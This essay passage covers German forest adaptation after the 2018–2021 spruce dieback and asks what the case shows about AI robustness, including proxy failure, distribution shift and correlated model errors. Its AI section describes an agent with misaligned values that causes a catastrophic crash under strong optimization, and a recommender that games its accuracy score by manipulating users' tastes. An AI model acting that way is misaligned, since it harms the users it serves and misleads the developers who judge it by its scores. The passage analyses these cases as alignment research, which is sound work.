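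The example below assumes a 25% chance of mild warming, a 50% chance of the middle forecast and a 25% chance of strong warming. The numbers are invented and show what a stand is worth in each case, out of 100.

| Trees planted | Mild warming | Middle forecast | Strong warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 90 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Species B | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Half of each | 60 | 65 | 50 | 60 |

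A forester who looks only at the middle forecast plants species A. Across all three climates, A and B do equally well on average, and planting both raises the worst result from 10 to 50 without lowering the average. In a real forest the mixture could do better still, because if one species dies young, the other can grow into the gaps.

Trees also have to survive the decades before the forecast climate arrives. A tree from southern Europe that might suit the summers of 2080 could freeze in the winter of 2035. Bolte and colleagues expect extreme cold to persist in Germany, and they think the climate may become more continental or unlike any existing one, but not Mediterranean.

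### Spreading the risk

Adding species helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each species has a 30% chance of failing on a site over the next century. In the second column of the table, the failures are independent. In the third, each species still has a 30% chance of failing, but this includes a 10% chance of a drought that kills them all.

| Number of species | Chance that all fail, independent | Chance that all fail, shared danger |
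|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% |

If all the species in a forest are vulnerable to the same drought, the third and fourth add little protection. A forester would do better to replace one of them with a tree that could survive the drought. This is the idea behind *functional diversity*, or combining trees that differ in traits such as drought tolerance and frost hardiness. Kehl and Revermann add that several species should share each important trait, so that the forest doesn't lose the trait when one species dies.

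A mixture also lets the forester postpone part of the decision, because each time he thins the stand, he can favour the species that have coped best so far. This only works if he keeps monitoring the trees. Kehl and Revermann recommend such *adaptive management* because they doubt that any forest, however well its species are chosen, will stay resistant for good.

Foresters can also spread risk within a species by using seed from several places. Norway spruce from the warm, dry lowlands of north-eastern Germany withstands drought better than spruce from wetter mountains in the south. But the trees best adapted to warmth often grow at the warm edge of a species' range, and those stands are also in danger of dying out. If they do, the next generation of spruce could lack some of the genes it needs most.

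*Assisted migration* means moving seed or species to places where they may suit the future climate. Bolte and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A forester can bring in beech from further south within the tree's existing range, extend the range of a European species, for example by planting downy oak in northern Germany, or introduce a new species such as Lebanon cedar.

Bauhus and colleagues describe a study by Chakraborty and colleagues in which the seed best suited to the future climate was not local. Europe's forests could take up 34 to 41% less carbon in 2061–2080 if they consisted only of today's local strains. Bauhus and colleagues want Germany to reconsider the official regions that govern where forest seed may come from.

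This result also depends on climate projections, so it would be risky to replace all local seed with seed from one southern region. Mixing the two makes more sense, because the local trees have survived local frosts and the southern ones may cope better with hotter summers.

Natural regrowth also spreads the risk, because many more seedlings come up than the site can support, and those that suit it survive. Sowing has some of the same advantage over planting because it starts with more individuals. But drought and frost can select only among the species present.

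### Clearing dead stands or leaving them

Clearing used to be standard practice after storms and beetle outbreaks. Even after the beetles have left, owners may clear a site to sell some of the wood, make planting easier and avoid sending people to work under dead trees. Bauhus and colleagues warn that the increase in deadwood is making forestry work less safe and fire planning necessary.

Critics argue that bare ground heats up and dries out, heavy machines compact the soil, and the site loses nutrients. The ecologist Pierre Ibisch, one of these critics, had also criticised the climate envelopes in 2008. *Der Wald in Deutschland auf dem Weg in die Heißzeit* (Ibisch 2021), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, reports temperatures above 40 °C in thinned-out pine forests on the hottest day of 2019. It also estimates that about 96,000 hectares of badly damaged and mostly cleared conifer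 forest will release a net 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over 30 years.

That is roughly 310 tonnes per hectare. An owner deciding whether to clear the trees would need to know how much of this he could avoid by leaving them to rot instead of selling some for wood products.

The evidence on heat and soil is a good reason not to clear every site completely. Kehl and Revermann report that in Brandenburg, foresters planted pines on cleared land after forest fires, and most of the pines died within a year. They add that the federal conservation agency wants owners to clear damaged sites only partly or not at all.

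Many owners already leave some of the damaged wood in the forest. BMEL reports that damaged timber stayed on 34% of the affected land, or about 680,000 hectares. Not all of this area was standing dead forest. Some owners probably left the wood because it was worth too little to remove.

### Planting or natural regrowth

Several large public owners now prefer natural regrowth to sowing, and sowing to planting. Natural regrowth is cheap, and seedlings that are never moved keep their root systems intact, which may help them in a drought.

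The argument for planting is that the climate is changing too fast for trees to keep up on their own. Kölling points out in *Klimagerechter Waldumbau in der Forstwirtschaft* that today's warming is far faster than the warming after the last ice age, when trees also migrated, and that fields and towns now block their way. Bolte and colleagues also question the old rules that local seed is always best and that natural regrowth is always the best basis for adapting a forest.

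The evidence that forests adapt better when left unmanaged is weak, at least for beech, though some conservationists want to leave more forest alone for this reason. In a study by Meyer and colleagues (2022) that Kehl and Revermann describe, managed beech forests had no higher death rate from drought than unmanaged ones. Older and taller trees were more likely to die in the managed forests, while most of the trees that died in the unmanaged ones were growing in the shade of others.

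Kehl and Revermann recommend deciding site by site whether to plant or rely on natural regrowth. Natural regrowth has a good chance on small clearings with enough drought-tolerant trees nearby to supply seed. A large clearing surrounded by spruce will most likely grow back as spruce, so planting makes more sense there. An owner can also combine the two by planting groups of missing species and letting the rest regrow naturally.

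Bauhus and colleagues object to subsidies that favour natural regrowth or any other method. They seem right, because a general rule would push some owners towards the wrong method for their site. Without one, though, the subsidies are harder to administer, since officials have to judge whether each plan suits the land.

A trial led by Andreas Bolte of the Thünen Institute compares three approaches on nearly bare sites. According to the science news service idw, researchers leave one site alone, replant another in the conventional way and plant the third with species they expect to withstand the future climate. Researchers can see within a few years which seedlings survive, but they will need decades to learn which forest lasts.

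### Introduced trees

Douglas fir appeals to owners because it is a conifer they can sell in place of spruce. But its prospects in Germany were unclear from the climate envelopes, and it may speed up soil acidification because it takes up little nitrate.

A federal and state working group on forest genetic resources recommends a wider range of trees. Its list includes the native hornbeam and small-leaved lime, and introduced species such as Nordmann fir, Oriental beech, Atlas cedar and Turkish hazel. The introduced species could help if native trees fail, but foresters have less experience of how they cope with German winters, pests and diseases. Planting them in small groups across many sites would show how they do without making a whole district depend on them.

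Introduced trees still cover little land. Between 2012 and 2022, their share of the main stand rose only from 4.7% to 4.9%, and their share of young growth from 8% to 9.3%. Black cherry, an American species that conservation authorities consider invasive, accounted for 83% of the increase in young growth. It spreads by itself in thin pine forests, so the increase is not evidence of a planting boom. Bauhus and colleagues note that Douglas fir and red oak still regenerate mainly under trees of their own species.

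### What counts as mixed forest

According to the 2022 inventory, 79% of Germany's forest is mixed, compared with 76% in a 2021 government report printed by the Bundestag. Under the official definition, however, even a stand of 90% spruce and 10% pine counts as mixed.

Ecologists often measure diversity by the effective number of species, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one species' share of the stand. A monoculture has a value of 1, and two species in equal shares give a value of 2. A stand with shares of 90% and 10%, which only just counts as mixed, has a value of 1.2, much closer to a monoculture than to an even mixture. A stand that just meets the Bavarian target, with 70% spruce and 30% of one other species, has a value of 1.7.

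The effective number of species doesn't show whether the trees would survive the same drought. An equal mixture of spruce and beech gets the same score as an equal mixture of oak and pine on any site. To judge how well mixing species protects Germany's forests, the inventory teams would need to report how much of each stand would remain if its most vulnerable species died.

The official share of mixed forest is still useful as a trend, and it has risen. In addition, 77% of the forest now has two or more layers of trees, so in many places young trees are already growing that can replace the old ones when they die. But the share can also rise without much progress, because a pure spruce stand that dies and grows back as spruce with a few birches can count as newly mixed forest.

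### What has grown back

In Germany, forest almost always returns after a disturbance. Kehl and Revermann report that sites often have a dense enough cover of young trees after three to five years, although small patches stay open. Birch and aspen are usually among the first trees to grow, and Bauhus and colleagues expect the share of birch to rise after the recent losses. Where regrowth fails, the usual causes are extreme weather, a lack of seed trees, thick litter or grass, and browsing by deer.

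Natural regrowth accounts for 91% of young forest, up from 85% in the previous inventory. Half of the young growth has a natural or very natural mix of species, compared with 37% of the main stand.

However, spruce makes up more than half of the young growth under old spruce, so many of these stands would return as spruce if the old trees died. The share of spruce could be different on bare land. Under old oaks, only 12.6% of the young growth is oak, although oak is one of the species foresters hope will cope with a hotter climate.

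No national figures compare regrowth on cleared and uncleared land. But BMEL has records of where damaged wood stayed in the forest, so researchers could compare the young trees on both kinds of site. They would have to account for owners having cleared the most accessible and most badly damaged land first.

The success of forest conversion may depend largely on deer. Bauhus and colleagues report that browsing had weakened about a quarter of the young trees between 20 and 130 cm tall. In a fifth of cases it had damaged the top bud, which a tree needs to grow straight up. Fenced areas were only slightly better off, perhaps because many fences had gaps or went up after the damage.

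Deer prefer to eat trees other than spruce and pine, so a site that starts with many species can end up mostly spruce and pine even if its owner planted something else. Spruces that came up in 2020 will reach the age that bark beetles prefer when they turn 60 in 2080, and the climate will likely be warmer then than it was during the dieback of 2018–2021.

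## What the case can support in arguments about AI robustness

### Who compares AI to German forestry

Writers on technology often use German forestry as a warning. Many know it from *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott argued that governments simplify what they manage so that they can measure and control it, and that in doing so they push aside what he called *metis*, the practical knowledge gained from long experience.

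In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies Scott's example to AI. She describes how eighteenth-century German foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals to make them more profitable and easier to measure. Timber production rose, and the method became a world standard. But the foresters had also cleared the undergrowth. The soil degraded, the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms, and after several generations the forest began to die. Schmer-Galunder sees a similar risk in AI systems that learn mostly from English text and so encode one dominant worldview. She concludes that optimizing a complex system for a crude measure destroys the conditions that sustain it.

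Farrell and Berjon's *We Need To Rewild The Internet* tells much the same story about the internet, where Google's and Apple's browsers had almost 85% of the market in April 2024. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay on how software reduces people and places to categories, mentions the forest only in a phrase. Alexander (2017) writes in *Book Review* that the planners chose Norway spruce.

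The dieback of 2018–2021 seems to play no part in these comparisons. Alexander wrote a year before it began. Schmer-Galunder could have used it, but her account ends with the older decline.

The older story also fits the growth records badly. Spruce grew faster in 2000 than in 1960, which one would not expect if it had worn out the soil. Nitrogen from polluted air may have offset some of the damage, but the records are still a reason not to apply the story to German spruce in general.

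Some writers doubt that Scott's argument carries over to AI. He criticised planning by explicit rules, and *High Modernism made our world* points out that a language model is nothing like a rule. The essay leaves open whether such a model might capture some of the practical knowledge that planners threw away or might make the problem worse. *Metis AI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that AI can learn the habits of a particular system, but holds that some tasks depend on knowledge that formalizing destroys.

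### Proxy failure and distribution shift

The older story and the dieback are examples of different failures. In the older story, foresters judged their method by its first harvests, and pursuing those harvests ruined the soil that later ones needed. This is *proxy failure*, in which people optimize a stand-in for what they want and end up with less of the real thing. *against proxy* gives the example of caring about education but measuring test scores. The dieback is an example of distribution shift, in which a system can fail because conditions have changed, even if its objective is exactly right. Owners of the dead spruce stands had pursued the timber they wanted, but lost it when conditions changed.

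*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows how proxy failure can happen in a world that does not change. In its example, an AI agent controls two railway switches, and its values match the humans' in three of the four possible settings.

| Setting of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
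| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One way to model stronger optimization is to multiply the probability of each setting by e^(kg), where g is the setting's value to the agent and k is the agent's optimizing power, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. If the agent starts by choosing at random, the average value to humans is 0.50. It falls to 0.49 when k is 1, to 0.26 when k is 10 and to below 0.01 when k is 50, while the average value to the agent rises from 0.75 to almost 1. An agent with these values therefore does little harm when it optimizes weakly but nearly always causes the crash when it optimizes strongly.

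Cross and colleagues then ask how strictly developers would have to test an agent's values to exclude every catastrophic case. If humans consider no state of the world perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can let a catastrophic agent pass. If they consider 10 states out of 100 perfect, the agent's values must differ from theirs in fewer than 11 states. In a version of the model with continuous values, no test of this kind is strict enough.

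These results concern what could pass the test, not what training is likely to produce. They also concern optimizing power that grows without limit. The practical advice is to limit optimization, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

To tell the two failures apart, one can hold conditions constant and check whether more optimization still makes the outcome worse. If it does, the objective is at fault. The two failures can also occur together, because a powerful optimizer may create conditions that nobody considered when choosing the objective.

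Schmer-Galunder's warning about crude measures is mainly about proxy failure. The dieback was a failure even when judged by timber alone, so it is more useful in arguments about distribution shift.

### Good results under familiar conditions

Before 2018, spruce had a long record of good growth, but that record could not show how the trees would cope with three dry years. Machine learning has the same problem, called *underspecification*, which D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the training data not singling out one solution. Many versions of a model then fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data.

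A small example shows how. A model has to predict y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. The true rule is y = x₁, but in all the training data x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal. Any model of the form

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

is then perfect on the training data, whatever the value of a. If conditions change so that x₂ = −x₁, the prediction becomes (2a − 1)x₁. The model is still perfect if a is 1, always predicts zero if a is 0.5, and gets the sign wrong every time if a is 0. More training data of the same kind would never reveal the difference, just as average growth did not reveal how sensitive lowland spruce in Baden-Württemberg was to dry summers.

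Even data that do distinguish between two solutions may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on a theory of Bayesian learning in which the preferred solution is, roughly, the one with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L the average error and λ a measure of the solution's complexity. Suppose that the intended solution has an error 0.01 lower than a cruder one but a complexity 10 higher. The cruder one wins until n reaches about 9,100. (The numbers are invented, and real training follows this theory only approximately.) A developer could therefore have data that favour the right solution and still get the wrong one.

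*OODBench* (2026) compares how models that interpret both images and text perform on images that are merely hard and on images unlike those the models were built for. Across 1,000 random sets of hard images, the pattern of failures was nearly the same each time, with correlations above 0.9. On the unfamiliar images, the correlation with the hard set was −0.65. Testing a model on hard but familiar cases was therefore a poor substitute for testing it on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, foresters learned little from ordinary storms about an outbreak across Central Europe.

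A measure chosen under familiar conditions can also fail under new ones. *Perplexity*, a common measure of language models, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the right answers, so lower is better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through successive stages of training. On familiar data, perplexity and performance improved together, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

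Overconfidence can produce this result. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 0.01% on the tenth, it is 90% accurate and has a perplexity of about 2.5. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on seven questions. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30% and a wrong answer more. It is 70% accurate and has a perplexity of about 2.1. A developer who chose by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

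The evidence for this first argument is good, but its conclusion is modest. Results under familiar conditions leave a system's behaviour under new ones uncertain, but they do not show that it will be bad. The tests on models also establish this point without the forestry case.

### Whether harder optimization makes models brittle

Broad evidence from language models contradicts the bolder claim that a system becomes more brittle the harder people optimize it. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues (2023) in which models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data. The paper treats this tendency as so ordinary that its analysis removes the effect before measuring whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another.

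"Brittle" can mean that a system loses more than an alternative when conditions change, or that it then performs worse than the alternative. In an invented example, a model's accuracy on shifted data is 0.9 times its accuracy on familiar data, minus 15 percentage points. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data then gets 57% on shifted data, and one with 90% gets 66%. The better model loses slightly more, 24 points instead of 23, but it is still the better choice in both conditions. The ranking of spruce and beech did change, because spruce earned more in ordinary years but died far more often in the drought.

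Highly optimized tolerance assumes a fixed budget for protection. AI developers often improve a model by adding data and computing power, which is more like enlarging the budget. This may be why better models often do better both on data that resembles their training data and on data that doesn't. The theory should fit better when developers keep the model and data the same and only tune harder for one test.

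The study of perplexity comes closer to that situation because it follows a single model. As training went on, the model's confidence grew even on shifted data, but its answers did not improve steadily. Some later versions could still predict well but assigned far too much confidence to wrong answers. This is a kind of brittleness for a user who relies on a model's stated confidence to decide when to check its work.

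A model could also protect its users by recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this ability in 56 image classifiers. Among models with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of an ordinary classifier of the same standard type, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, there was almost no correlation (−0.082).

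A correlation this small accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. It shows that further accuracy stopped helping, but not that it did much harm. Many of the less accurate models had gone through *adversarial training*, which prepares a model for deliberately manipulated images. That training lowered their accuracy on ordinary images, so protection against one danger worsened performance elsewhere, as in the theory.

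Optimization can also reduce variety. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, criticise the tuning of language models to human preferences for making their writing more uniform. The usual method raises the probability of outputs that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving away from its original habits. In the ideal case, each output's new probability is proportional to

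p·e^(r/β),

where p is its original probability, r its score and β the strength of the penalty. If a model originally uses one phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, and people score the first one point higher, the first rises to 80% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 0.25. The harder the optimization, the rarer the second phrase becomes.

Hua and Raley write about language and literature, and a model that always uses the same phrase may still perform well in new conditions. But variety can matter when many people rely on the same model, or on several models that have learned the same patterns.

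### Models that fail together

Pure spruce stands shared a weakness, so one drought could damage them all. Language models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The figure was 97% for two related models from Meta and 99.87% for one model from Google and one from the company Writer, although neither company had announced any link between them. The Google and Writer models were wrong together on about 22% of all the questions, so a hidden link is a much more likely explanation than coincidence.

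More accurate models also tended to share more errors, which suggests a different danger. Developers may improve each model's performance, even under new conditions, while making the models more alike.

Asking several models and taking the majority answer may therefore not help much. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 real models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

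The vote may have been less accurate than the best model simply because some of the others were weak. Stronger evidence of shared weaknesses is that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As with species in mixed stands, adding models helps only if they have different weaknesses.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several of Anthropic's Claude models. All four models compared were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. They also repeated their shared mistakes fairly consistently, so a user could not have spotted these by asking again. But the sample was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

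The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model the same question several times. For any two models, it pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer.

For example, two models each answer a question five times. One is wrong three times and the other twice, always with the same wrong answer. Of the 25 pairs of answers, 6 share the error and 6 are both right. Excluding the pairs in which both are right gives an agreement of 6 out of 19, or 32%. Counting only the pairs in which both are wrong would give 100%. The higher figure measures how similar the mistakes are, while the lower one also reflects how often one model is right when the other is wrong.

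Whether shared errors do much harm depends on whether the losses add up. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against a quick analogy with agriculture. They consider companies that all use one algorithm to rank job applicants. Critics fear that this will shut more people out of work. But if there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs, 10 people will be left without a job whether the companies use one algorithm or 90, so sharing an algorithm only changes which people are left out.

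Hedden and Raghavan accept that using several algorithms has some advantages, because companies can combine different judgments and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates. They add that a single system combining all the algorithms could do at least as well, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. A shared algorithm can also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to check.

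Farming is different because there is no fixed number of losses. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) argues that errors in a shared model can add up across farms and create costs for the whole system. If each farm's error has a standard deviation σ and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the average error across n farms has a standard deviation of

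σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 100 farms and a typical error of 10 kg of fertilizer per hectare, the average is off by about 1 kg if the errors are independent, 7 kg if their correlation is 0.5, and 10 kg if all the farms make the same error. Adding more farms would hardly reduce the error in the last two cases.

The dieback resembled the farms much more than the job market. One owner's dead spruces did not save anyone else's, and the losses lowered timber prices for all owners. The dieback is therefore a useful comparison for AI systems that control crops, trade in markets or run power grids, but a poor one for systems that allocate a fixed number of places.

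*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) the result that a shared rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave everyone worse off overall than separate, less accurate judgments would. Spruce owners faced a similar problem, because each could have good reasons to plant the same tree as his neighbours.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that whole sectors may come to depend on a few large models. The measurements so far support only part of this warning. They show that models make the same mistakes on exam questions, but not that they would all fail at once if conditions changed. To test that, researchers would have to measure shared errors before and after such a change.

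### Systems that change their own conditions

An AI system can change the conditions in which it works, much as the beetle outbreak reinforced itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's data that its own predictions or behaviour have caused.

Its example is a system that recommends articles and gets a better score when it correctly predicts what people will click. The system can improve its predictions by learning what people like, or by changing what they like so that they become easier to predict.

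Suppose 55% of a user's clicks are on sport, so the system shows only sport. If this closes a fifth of the gap between sport's share of clicks and 100% each week, that share reaches about 82% after four weeks. A system that always predicts sport has then raised its accuracy from 55% to 82% without learning anything about the user, and its developers might take the increase as a sign of success.

The paper calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if the incentive did not exist. A change in training could make the system start acting on it, even if the objective stayed the same. Developers would have to check the system again after such a change, because one that had not influenced its users' tastes might begin to do so.

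Financial markets may allow a stronger kind of feedback. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI systems that trade on similar signals, move prices and then learn from data that include those price movements. In the model, people also come to depend on the systems, which makes the change hard to reverse. The model is theoretical and does not measure real markets. The closest parallel in the German case may be the sawmills rather than the beetles, because the mills' investment in conifers made it costly for owners to grow anything else.

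Schmer-Galunder cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which language models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text gradually lost the variety of the original data. This *model collapse* shows that a system can damage its own source of training material, much as foresters damage the soil in the older forestry story she tells. But collapse depends on developers training on generated text, and they can choose other data.

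The outbreak illustrates this imperfectly because it made the forest's losses obvious, whereas a recommendation system's own score can keep improving as the system changes its users. In these examples, past data become a worse guide as the system acts, so a test that was adequate at the start may not stay adequate.

### Where trees and models differ

An owner who planted spruce in 1950 could not adapt those trees in 2007, when the warnings became more precise. Developers can retrain or replace a model within months, so they need not face the long delay that made German forests vulnerable. But a faulty update can reach every user at once, while foresters took decades to plant the same tree across a country.

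Developers can also test a model on simulated changes in conditions before anyone uses it, whereas nobody could have put a whole spruce forest through the weather of 2018–2020 in advance. This is a large advantage, but a simulation covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The older forest models, for example, could not predict a large outbreak that began with drought alone.

A developer can withdraw a model that fails, but this limits the damage only if users have an alternative. A hospital or a bank that has built its work around one model may not have one, like a sawmill that can only cut conifers. If many such institutions use the same model, withdrawing it disrupts all of them at once.

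The spruce dieback provides little evidence about how fast an AI failure would spread. Beetles spread from tree to tree, but one model's wrong answer does not generally make another model more likely to fail. It can if the second model learns from that answer or acts on it, and *Expert Assessment* warns of failures that arise only when several AI systems interact. But people have to connect the systems first, and they can put checks between them.

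The danger is greater for AI in one respect, because copies of a model are identical. Their answers may vary a little by chance, but they all share the model's weaknesses. Spruces of the same age still differ from one another, and in the Austrian experiments some repelled the beetles while others did not.

### How much one case can show

The dieback seriously weakens the claim that a century of good results is enough to show that a system is safe, because it is a clear counterexample. It does not show that optimized systems always collapse when conditions change, and the planted spruce still standing in Bavaria is evidence that they don't.

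Most claims about AI lie between these extremes, and the case is much weaker evidence about them. Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how strong the evidence is. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A reader might start by giving a 40% chance to the claim that AI systems optimized for familiar conditions will often fail badly in new ones. The spruces would have died whether or not that claim is true, so the dieback is relevant only because forests and AI systems might both follow some general law about optimized systems. If that makes the dieback 1.1 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the reader should move from 40% to about 42%. A direct test on AI systems, with a result 5 times as likely if the claim is true, would move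 the reader to 77%. These numbers are invented, but even a fairly small experiment on AI models would be much stronger evidence than the dieback.

Selection bias weakens the evidence further. Writers tell the story of German forestry because it ended badly, and they would seldom write about an optimized system that survived a change in conditions. If writers could find such a disaster whether disasters of this kind were common or rare, finding one is almost no evidence of how common they are.

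The case may be better evidence about the people who run optimized systems than about the systems themselves. Forest owners heard warnings, saw good results and put off a costly change, and AI developers can face a similar choice. If the case supports a claim about such delays with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a reader who gave the claim a 40% probability would raise that to 50%. Even that ratio is generous, because a family with a few hectares of spruce differs in many ways from a large technology company. To draw stronger conclusions, researchers would need a list of optimized systems drawn up before anyone knew how they would fare, so that it included those that survived.
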